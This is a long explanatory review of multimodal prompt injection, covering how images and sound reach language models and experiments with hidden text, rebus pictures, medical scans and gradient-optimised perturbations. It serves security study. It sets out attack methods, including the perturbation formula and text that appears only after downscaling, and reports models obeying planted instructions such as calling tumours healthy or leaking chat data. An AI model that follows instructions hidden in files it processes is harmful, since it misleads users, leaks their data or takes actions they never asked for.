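# Multimodal prompt injection: how instructions hidden in images and audio reach language models

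## How pictures and sound enter a language model, and what prompt injection means

Multimodal prompt injection is an attack on language models that accept pictures or sound as well as typed text. An attacker places an instruction in an image or a recording. When a user gives that file to an assistant, for example to describe a photo or summarise a meeting, the assistant follows the attacker's instruction alongside the user's request or in place of it. The attacker needs no password or access to the assistant's servers.

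A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also takes images as input. An audio-language model takes sound directly, without first transcribing speech. OpenAI brought image input to ChatGPT with GPT-4V in 2023, and Google and Anthropic added it to their own assistants. Some voice assistants can now search the web or send email on a spoken request.

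### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an instruction that someone placed in the material it processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software pastes each CV into a prompt that tells a model to score it against the job requirements. One candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction. He does this without access to the recruiter's system.

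In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through content that the user or the system supplies to the model. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own safety rules.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained. By his test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. A user who attacks a developer's application therefore also commits prompt injection, of the direct sort. Researchers draw the line in different places. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible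 Auditory Prompt Injection*, count jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection, while Fan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unbridled Icarus*, a survey of attacks through images, list jailbreak and prompt injection as separate aims.

Whether an attack is called an injection or a jailbreak matters less than who carries it out and who it harms. A model that follows an injected instruction to email a user's files to a stranger may not break any of its safety rules, because it is supposed to send email. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives only partial protection against injection, and a good score on jailbreak tests is weak evidence that a model resists it.

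Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant that reads web pages and email takes in text from strangers. An attacker could plant an instruction on a page that a search will find, send it in a message that the assistant opens unprompted, or put it in text that a user copies and pastes. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications they built around GPT-4. In one mock application, an email told the assistant to forward it to every contact, and the assistant did. In another, the assistant wrote the attacker's instruction into its long-term memory, and the instruction took effect again after a reset.

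These worked examples were good evidence that prompt injection can happen, but not of how often it does. In one, the researchers gave LLaVA, an open vision-language model, an image containing an instruction meant to make it misidentify what the image showed. They described this as the first visual prompt injection they knew of, and noted that the instruction acts on the language model, whereas older attacks on image classifiers act on the component that processes the image.

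### The attacker's position

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can control. Later work on images and sound mostly follows the threat model that Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) set out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. In it, the attacker controls only the image or recording and cannot see or choose what the user asks. The user means no harm, and nobody has tampered with the model beforehand.

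An assistant without internet access is still at risk, because the user can give it a file that contains hidden instructions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of a photo in a job applicant's CV, a picture in a marketing email and a voice message on WhatsApp. Chen and colleagues add online meetings, where any participant can reach the note-taking assistant by speaking or playing a clip, and agents that fetch media from web pages and chat groups on their own.

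The attacker cannot know what the user will ask, so the file has to work whether the user wants a summary, a translation or the name of the song. If the user will look at the picture or listen to the clip, the instruction also has to go unnoticed. This second difficulty is much smaller when an agent collects the file on its own, since there may be nobody looking or listening. Researchers put a lot of effort into making attacks imperceptible, which is unnecessary for some deployments.

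The harm an attacker can do depends on the assistant's tools, the outside functions it can call. A chatbot with no tools can still give the user a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site, and one with tools can also take actions. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

### From pixels to entries in a sequence

LLaVA is a good model to follow step by step because its developers published the design and much of the attack research uses it. Software first splits the user's typed question into tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. That vector is the token's embedding. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, each embedding has 5,120 numbers, so a question of a dozen tokens becomes 12 rows of 5,120 numbers.

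The image has to be converted to the same form. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors, is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The encoder cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, giving 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. It produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so each vector reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels.

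A vector of 1,024 numbers does not fit into a language model that expects 5,120, so a further component, the projection, converts one into the other. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, writes this as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad \text{with } Z_v = g(X_v)$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the encoder's output, $W$ a matrix that the system learns in training, and $H_v$ the result: vectors of the same size as word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network. The sizes in the worked example run as follows.

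| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Image | 336 × 336 pixels |
| Patches | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| After the encoder | 576 × 1,024 |
| After the projection | 576 × 5,120 |
| The user's question | 12 × 5,120 |
| What the language model receives | 588 × 5,120 |

About 98 per cent of the rows come from the picture, so a stranger's file can take up far more of the input than a short request, though this doesn't mean it has 98 per cent of the influence. Other configurations use even more image vectors. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image vectors, works with up to 2,880 per image in a higher-resolution successor of LLaVA, and with eight video frames of 256 vectors each.

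Bagdasaryan and colleagues compress all this into one line:

$$\theta(x^T, x^I) = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta^T_{emb}(x^T) \,\|\, \phi^I_{enc}(x^I)\big)$$

Here $x^T$ is the text and $x^I$ the image. The function $\theta^T_{emb}$ looks up the text embeddings, $\phi^I_{enc}$ encodes the image, and the double bar joins the two lists. The decoder $\theta_{dec}$, the main body of the language model, takes the joined list and produces the next token. The formula leaves out the projection and doesn't specify which list comes first. LLaVA puts the image first (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

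That formula does not mark the user's words as a command or the picture as data. Its two arguments come from different functions, but the decoder receives them as one list, and no term records who wrote which part or whom to obey. David C makes the same point about text by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack it is named after. A database query can keep a slot for outside data, and the database engine cannot run anything an attacker writes there as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it.

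During training, developers first adjust the projection alone, until the language model can reproduce a picture's caption from the projected vectors. They then train the system on a large collection of instructions and answers about pictures, and *From Pixels to Prompts* credits this second stage with most of what the finished assistant can do. The language model learns to use image vectors much as it uses words, so if it learns to read a street sign, it can also read an instruction written on one.

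### What the formula leaves out

Many systems use special tokens to mark where an image begins and ends. Chat systems also tag each part of a conversation as the developer's system instructions, the user's input, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. A model therefore receives some information about where text came from, but how much that information affects its behavior is a separate question.

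Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this for text in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal state, which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that state. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent with every tag removed and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user tags, so style affected the result more than the tags did.

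Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion of roles, from 2 per cent where it was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. These results concern typed text and may not carry over unchanged to words a model reads from a picture. They do show that a role tag is a hint the model may or may not use, rather than a barrier.

A model that ignored all writing in images would be safer against hidden instructions but much less useful, because genuine requests can arrive that way too. People photograph a worksheet and ask for the answers, or paste a screenshot of an email from their boss and say "do this". For this reason, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), which trains models to rank the system's instructions above the user's, deliberately renders user requests as images. A model could probably detect that words came from an image, but this wouldn't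 identify who wrote them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) computes the average internal vector at text positions and at image positions, and takes the difference as a direction that separates the two.

Some models handle images differently from LLaVA. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, like LLaVA, feeds continuous image vectors into the language model, but Emu3 converts pictures into discrete tokens from the same vocabulary as text, and BAGEL and Janus-Pro use separate paths for understanding and generating images. Flamingo, an earlier system from DeepMind, brings in image features through extra layers inside the language model instead of adding them to the sequence, so the description of a single joined list fits it less well. Information from the image still reaches the model's text processing, and changing how it gets there does not by itself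 add a rule about whose instructions to follow.

### How sound gets in

In the older design for voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model answers the transcript in text, and a separate synthesiser turns the answer into speech. According to Chen and colleagues, developers moved away from this design because the transcript loses tone and background sound, and each step adds delay. The transcript did help security, because instructions could reach the language model only as written words, which a filter could inspect.

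Audio-language models drop the transcript, and Chen and colleagues sort them into three designs.

- In the discrete-token design, the system extracts acoustic features from short stretches of sound and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The entries act as extra tokens, and the language model's vocabulary grows to include them.
- In the continuous-feature design there is no codebook. An adapter, often a small network like LLaVA's projection, converts the acoustic features into vectors that sit beside the text embeddings.
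- The hybrid design combines both kinds of vector, for the economy of tokens and the detail of continuous features.

In each case the decoder receives sound and text together, and the formula for images holds with a recording in place of the picture. A typed question about a picture enters the model separately from the image, but a spoken command goes through the same encoder as the data. If a user says "summarise this" and plays a recording of someone talking, the model receives two voices and has to distinguish the command from the data by their sound and meaning.

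A defender can still run a speech recogniser next to an audio-language model and check its transcript. But the two are different networks, so an attacker can try to make audio that they interpret differently.

### Three routes for an instruction

The most direct route is to put the instruction in words the model can read or hear, either as printed text in a picture, which is called typographic injection, or as a spoken sentence in a recording. The attacker needs no mathematics or knowledge of the model's internals, but the model must be able to read. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried adding written or spoken prompts to the inputs of LLaVA and PandaGPT, another open model of the time, and report that this did not work, although Greshake and colleagues had shown it working in their one example on LLaVA. The most likely explanation is that early models read text in images poorly and inconsistently.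 If so, models become more exposed to this attack as they get better at reading.

Attackers can also use an adversarial perturbation, a set of small changes to pixels or sound samples computed to steer the model's output. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels consists of 338,688 numbers. The attacker chooses an output, calculates how a small change to each number would affect the probability of getting it, adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. The altered image need not contain words, so OCR, software that extracts text from images, may find no text in it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method for their image and sound examples, and Chen and colleagues used it to make recordings whose changes pass as natural reverberation.

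The remaining route is through preprocessing, the work software does on a file before it reaches the encoder. An encoder that accepts 336 by 336 pixels cannot take a full-size phone photo, so software has to shrink the photo or cut it into tiles. The model receives the processed copy, while the user sees the original. An attacker who knows how a service shrinks images can make one whose text appears only in the smaller version. That text is ordinary and readable, but the user never had a chance to see it.

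### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to calculate directly how to change each pixel. This makes computing a perturbation far easier than in a black-box attack, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Fan and colleagues note that traditional black-box methods needed thousands of queries to succeed, which costs money and is easy to detect. They also describe grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows one component, such as a publicly available image encoder, or has a similar model to practise on. Grey-box attackers rely on transfer, which is when an attack computed on one model also works on another.

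Pictures suit this kind of computation better than text does, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word can only be replaced with another word. Fan and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which optimising an image was about 12 times as fast as optimising text.

White-box access is a realistic assumption for many models, though a generous one for the closed models of the largest companies. Plenty of developers publish their models' parameters, and Chen and colleagues point out that some commercial voice services are closely related to models that anyone can download.

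### Reading an attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{trials in which the attack succeeded}}{\text{all trials}}$$

Success rates from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because the studies define trials and success differently. One may count a wrong description of a picture as a success, while another may require an agent to upload a file of passwords. The first is much easier to achieve, and some of the wrong descriptions would have happened without an attack, so a study that counts them needs a control run on clean images.

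How often a prompt injection succeeds depends as much on the attack as on the model. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that hid an order to upload a file of secrets. With a plain fake command, most of the models complied in 0 to 2 per cent of trials, and one complied in 26 per cent. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the range was 56 to 70 per cent. The first test alone would have made most of those models look safe. Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent for their recordings across 13 models, with user requests that were not used to create the attack. Those rates depend on white-box access and cover six misbehaviours, which range from refusing to help to misusing tools. A black-box attack that works one time in ten might well be a bigger worry in practice.

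Some published figures give the share of attacks prevented rather than the share that succeeded. Willison (2025) reproduces on his weblog a table from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, with prevention scores of 71 per cent without safeguards and 89 per cent with them. These correspond to attack success rates of 29 and 11 per cent.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that an attack succeeds at least once. If an attack works in 10 per cent of independent trials, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Real attempts are seldom independent, but an attacker who can email a thousand people does not need a high success rate per email. Even if an attack fails in all of 100 trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

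Comparisons within one study, using the same models, tasks and scoring, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. When Ye and colleagues rephrased their forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Little else had changed, which suggests that the style contributed to the original success rate.

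## Experiments with readable text in images

Written words in a picture could mislead AI systems before chat assistants accepted pictures. CLIP, the image encoder inside LLaVA, can also classify photos on its own. It turns the photo and each candidate label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the photo's. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photo, a drawing or a written word, which makes CLIP easy to fool. It classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a poodle with dollar signs over it as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. For a meerkat with "iPod" printed across it eight times, Goh and colleagues report that CLIP's confidence was 95.5 per cent for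 iPod and 0.2 per cent for meerkat.

CLIP makes this mistake much less often when the candidate labels are better worded, so it evidently detects the apple as well as the note. The weakness is still widespread. Misleading text cut accuracy by an average of 26 per cent across 99 vision-language models in SCAM, a benchmark of photographed labels cited in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots. Labels added by computer did about as much harm as handwritten ones, which matters because most of the experiments below add their text by computer.

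*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, separates attacks in which a model takes text in an image as evidence about the scene from attacks in which it takes the text as an instruction. A note saying "iPod" belongs to the first kind because it doesn't tell the model to do anything. Only the second kind is prompt injection, but researchers use the name for both. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a false label and an order to lie can produce the same wrong answer.

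### The first demonstrations on GPT-4V

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote an instruction in off-white letters on a white square, so that the image looked blank. The instruction was to say that it didn't know what the text said and to mention a 10 per cent off sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. When Goodside uploaded the image and asked what it said, the model did both. Willison published the example in a blog post that October. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* describes a more practical version, in which Daniel Feldman planted an instruction on a résumé.

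Another image in Willison's post made ChatGPT leak part of the user's conversation. The model's reply contained a link to a picture on an outside server, with the private text included in the link. The chat window fetched the picture automatically, which sent the text to whoever ran the server. Willison was surprised that this worked, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw to OpenAI in April.

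The demonstrations show that the attack worked on a leading product without any computation, only months after Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to make plain text work on open models. Each demonstration is a single conversation, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed, and Goodside's question invited the model to look for text.

### How CLIP picks up writing

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how a word written in an image affects how CLIP classifies it. CLIP's image encoder has a series of layers, which update a vector for each image patch and a summary vector. At the end, CLIP compares the summary vector with the candidate labels. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions. A word in the corner of a photo can affect the summary vector only if some head copies information about the word into it.

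Hufe and colleagues printed a wrong category name at a random spot on photos from ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. At each layer of several versions of CLIP, they trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose abruptly. By the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate in every version they tested.

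To find the heads responsible, they gave each head $h$ a score for how much it attends to writing:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in W(x)} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a photo, $W(x)$ is the set of its patches that contain writing, and $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the head's attention to patch $t$ when it updates the summary vector. The fraction is the share of the head's attention that goes to text. Across 10,000 photos with text added along the bottom, a few heads scored far above the rest. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the abrupt rise came only after them. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also reacted to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photos.

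This is still only a correlation, so Hufe and colleagues intervened directly, forcing the heads to attend less to the patches and more to the summary vector itself. This removed much of the written labels' effect. In their illustration, the chance of the right answer for a firearm labelled "banana" rose from 3 to 75 per cent. Switching the heads off altogether, which meant removing at most a tenth of the total, raised accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet photos by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it by less than one point on clean ones. On photos of real written labels, the gain reached 31 points. In a version of CLIP built to diagnose skin lesions, where added text had lowered accuracy by up to 22 per cent, the same method recovered most of the loss.

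This probably doesn't fix chat assistants. LLaVA and similar models also pass the patch vectors to the language model, and Hufe and colleagues point out that written words can still reach the language model that way. An assistant also needs to read, and their method deliberately makes the encoder worse at it. Their experiments explain how a word comes to outweigh an object in CLIP, but they did not study the separate problem of how a language model comes to obey a sentence in a picture.

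### Conspicuous text and faint text

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 instructions that each told GPT-4-turbo to output a set phrase instead of describing a photo. They printed each instruction in bright letters across everyday photos from COCO, a standard image collection, and ran every photo five times. Two instructions worked every time, and the least successful worked 73 per cent of the time.

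These rates are less alarming than they look because Nagaraja and colleagues sent each photo without a user request, so the text in the picture was the model's only instruction. GPT-4-turbo clearly will act on words in an image, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would follow those words over a user's conflicting request. The researchers also don't say how many photos they used.

The attack got much weaker when Nagaraja and colleagues tried to hide the text. Matching each letter's colour to the patch of background behind it gave a success rate of 25 per cent at best, and blending the letters in pixel by pixel gave 10 per cent. A single muted colour for the whole text worked better, at 41 per cent, and tailoring the wording to the objects in each photo raised this to 64 per cent. The 64 per cent is the best result from several configurations, so a new set of photos might well give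 a lower rate. The researchers describe the text as nearly invisible, but they never showed the pictures to human viewers.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested Llava-Next-72B, a much larger successor of LLaVA with 72 billion parameters. The model had to choose the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photos from four options. Zhu strictly limited how far any colour value in the image could change. Faint text in each photo instructed the model to give a particular wrong option. Zhu compared this method with adversarial perturbations aimed at the same wrong option. The table gives the share of photos for which the model chose that option.

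| Largest change to any colour value | Faint text | Best transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of the full range | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 per cent | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 13 per cent | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Without an attack, the model got 9 per cent of the photos wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have picked the attacker's option about 3 per cent of the time without the text, so the text caused nearly all of the measured effect.

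Zhu concludes that text injection beats gradient-based attacks (those that compute a perturbation from the model's parameters) on large models, but the experiment shows only that it beats perturbations computed without the full target model. Computing them on the 72-billion-parameter target would have taken too much hardware, so Zhu used a 7-billion-parameter relative, or the image encoder that both models share, and relied on the perturbations transferring to the target. A perturbation computed on the target itself might have done far better. Still, most attackers have the same hardware problem, so this is the relevant comparison for them.

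The test also favours the text attack in two ways. Zhu reports the best result from several font sizes and numbers of repetitions, and the planted text named one of the options in the user's question. An attacker who plants an image on a website would not know those options.

### Medical images

A hospital is a plausible setting for this attack because many of its images come from outside, for example on a disc from another clinic. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image and fill in a report template. The injected text was an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. They placed this text in the typed prompt, in the image itself,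 or in a separate image sent just before, and varied the text's size and contrast.

Models miss some tumours without any attack, so Clusmann and colleagues defined attack success as the increase in the share of lesions missed.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
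| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The small mismatch in the first row appears in the published figures. The number of trials has a larger mismatch. The abstract gives 594 attacks, but the counts for each model in the results add up to 509. The researchers reused only 18 pictures, so the trials tell us much less than the same number of trials each using a different picture would.

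Faint text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as conspicuous text. The two Claude models resisted it better. Claude 3 Opus missed 14 per cent of lesions with low-contrast text and 35 per cent with no injected text, which gives some sense of how noisy these numbers are. Text in the preceding image did less harm overall than text in the image under examination. When Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models to behave ethically, the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 65 to 28 per cent, but the other three models showed no significant change. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't help those three either.

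If a model reported no abnormality but added that it had ignored abnormalities as instructed, Clusmann and colleagues counted the answer as harmless, because a doctor would notice the admission. The success rates therefore exclude some cases in which the model obeyed the instruction.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran a similar test on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. Their overlay imitated the status line of a detection program and reported, for instance, that there was no bleeding. This is false evidence, closer to the note on the apple than to an instruction. With the overlay on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74 to 22 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65 to 24 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 70 to 16 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.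 An overlay in the first frame alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 39 per cent. False text could also make the models report bleeding where there was none.

Operating-theatre screens do carry readouts from real equipment, so there is some reason to trust such a line. In a smaller test on ten clips with visible bleeding, Zhang and colleagues disguised the text as an equipment readout. The disguised text fooled o4-mini as often as the obvious overlay did, with accuracy at 50 per cent in both cases, but it worked less well on the other three models.

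Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. With the false overlay in place, both the descriptions and the verdicts went wrong. They infer that the text distorts what the model perceives and doesn't only override its final answer. This is possible, but the model could also have taken "no bleeding" from the overlay and written descriptions to match, and the written reasoning doesn't show which happened. Asking for this reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 per cent but lowered o4-mini's from 50 to 37.

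### Instructions without sentences

An image can convey an instruction without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes rows of small pictures that work like a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words. A printer, a waving person and a globe stood for "print hello world", and the model wrote a program that does so. A cat next to a document stood for `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file. Another sequence led to a command to delete a file. Software that scans images for text would not detect these instructions.

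NVIDIA attributes this to "early fusion", the design of models such as Meta's Llama 4, which process text and image vectors together from the first layer and so learn shared representations of both. Early fusion can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also puts image vectors and text into one sequence before the language model's first layer. More convincingly, NVIDIA also notes that the models' visible reasoning included a step labelled "Deciphering image puzzles" and that developers have trained recent models to solve this sort of problem.

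The evidence is a handful of videos. NVIDIA doesn't report the number of attempts, the success rate, or what the user had asked for. If the user had asked the model to interpret the pictures and write the code, the model did what it was asked. The demonstrations show that models can turn picture sequences into commands, but not whether they would do so against a user's wishes.

### Does better reading make a model easier to inject?

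A model can follow instructions in an image only if it can read them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images at 12 font sizes and gave them to four models. At the smallest size, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with about 1 per cent of requests or fewer. Compliance rose as the text became legible, then levelled off. Heavy blur reduced it again.

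For two of the four models, legible text in an image did not work as well as typed text, which suggests that a model's ability to read the text is not the only thing that matters.

| Model | Typed request | Same request as an image, at the most effective size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

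Larger letters made no further difference to GPT-4o or Claude, so the gap is probably not due to difficulty reading the text. The models seem to read the request and decline it. An earlier study found the opposite pattern. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite FigStep, in which harmful requests drawn as images succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on open models.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two separate models to measure the distance between each image's embedding and the embedding of the same words as text. The attack worked more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across font sizes. But larger text both reduces the distance and is easier for the model to read, so the correlation may reflect little more than legibility.

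In a preliminary test, Zhu separated reading from obeying more directly by showing several models a photo of a tiger with an instruction printed on it. All of them could report the text when asked. Only the larger ones, Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4, followed a simple instruction to say something else, and only GPT-4 followed a harder one to describe a cat instead. This weakens the idea that plain text failed on early open models because they read badly. Those early models may have read the text but been unable to follow it, although Zhu tested later versions than Bagdasaryan and colleagues did.

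Some evidence suggests that newer models resist these attacks better. On the surgical clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro and lost less accuracy under attack. Its output sometimes included a warning that the overlay didn't match the video, but the model still got half the answers wrong.

The results of Balakrishnan and colleagues are harder to apply to prompt injection because their experiment was a jailbreak. The user told the model to follow the image, which contained a harmful request. GPT-4o had the lowest compliance of the four models in their test but the highest attack success in the oncology study, where the injected text was only an instruction to call an organ healthy. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but this contrast would be expected if refusing harmful requests and resisting injection are separate skills.

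So getting better at reading text in images makes a model more vulnerable to attack, but only until it can make out the text. After that, its ability to follow instructions and its training in whose instructions to follow probably matter more. The newest models tested date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Nearly all these experiments count an attack as successful if the model writes the wrong thing. With an agent that sends email or edits files, the attacker gains nothing unless the agent chooses the right tool, fills in the right details and perhaps completes several steps, any of which the software may block or ask the user to approve. These success rates may therefore overstate the danger.

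These experiments could also understate the risk. They usually supplied one or two images, while an agent that works from screenshots or a robot that reads street signs may look at hundreds during a job.

These studies mostly left out the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. Clusmann and colleagues added no system instructions of their own, and Balakrishnan and colleagues switched off the guardrails on the commercial models. The surrounding software might block attacks that worked in these tests, or add dangers that a test of the model alone would miss. In the GPT-4V leak that Willison described, the model only wrote a reply, and the chat window sent the user's data to a stranger by loading an image.

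## Experiments with images altered by optimisation

An attacker who has a model's parameters can use an adversarial perturbation instead of readable text. The perturbation usually works on the model the attacker computed it for, but researchers disagree about how often the same image also works on other models. This matters most for closed products, whose parameters the attacker doesn't have.

### Computing the changes

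The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, a question that a user might ask about it, and a target output, such as a sentence recommending a fraudulent website. The attacker runs the model on the picture and the question and notes the probability the model gives the first token of the target. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The attacker then adds the first target token to the input, notes the probability of the second, and continues to the end of the target. The model's loss on the target is the sum of the token losses, which is low only if the model is likely to produce the whole text.

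Next, the attacker calculates how a small change to each colour value in the picture would change the loss. The list of results, one for each colour value, is called the gradient. The calculation works backwards from the output through every layer, as it does when developers train a neural network, but the attacker uses it to adjust the picture instead of the model's parameters. The attacker moves every colour value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the model on the altered picture, and repeats this many times.

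In the notation of the earlier formula for a vision-language model, the attacker is looking for

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x^T \in Q} L\big(\theta(x^T, x^I + \delta),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y^*$ the target output and $L$ the loss. $Q$ is a set of questions the user might plausibly ask, which the attacker needs because the real question is unknown. The limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any colour value. Limits of 16 or 32 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 are common in this research, or about 6 and 13 per cent of the full range. A simple version of each update is

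$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$$

where $\nabla_\delta L$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ the size of the step. If a colour value goes past the limit, the attacker moves it back to the limit before continuing.

A toy calculation shows why changes this small can have a large effect. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then adds 0.001 to the score, and together they add

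$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is hard to see. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. The attack works because the attacker knows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

For very small changes to an image, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The approximation gets worse as the image changes, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient at each step. A real image also gives the attacker hundreds of thousands of values to adjust instead of 1,000.

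### Steering a conversation through the model's own reply

Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned to this method after two simpler approaches, including adding plain written or spoken instructions to the input, failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT. The written instructions may have failed because models of that time could hardly read, as later work suggests. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the surgical-video tests) found that LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP could not recognise even black words on a white background.

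The other failed approach was to look for an image whose vectors matched the embeddings of a written instruction. The language model should then treat the image as if the user had typed the instruction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues blame the failure on the modality gap, the separation between the vectors a system produces for images or sound and those it uses for text. The image encoder and the table of word embeddings come from different models, and nobody trained them to produce matching vectors. There may be no image whose vectors come close enough to those of a given sentence.

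PandaGPT posed a further obstacle because its encoder compresses a whole image or recording into a single vector, the same size as the embedding of one text token, which cannot hold the embeddings of a ten-token sentence. The attack was also meant to leave the model able to discuss the picture with the user, and a perfect match would have prevented this by removing the picture's content.

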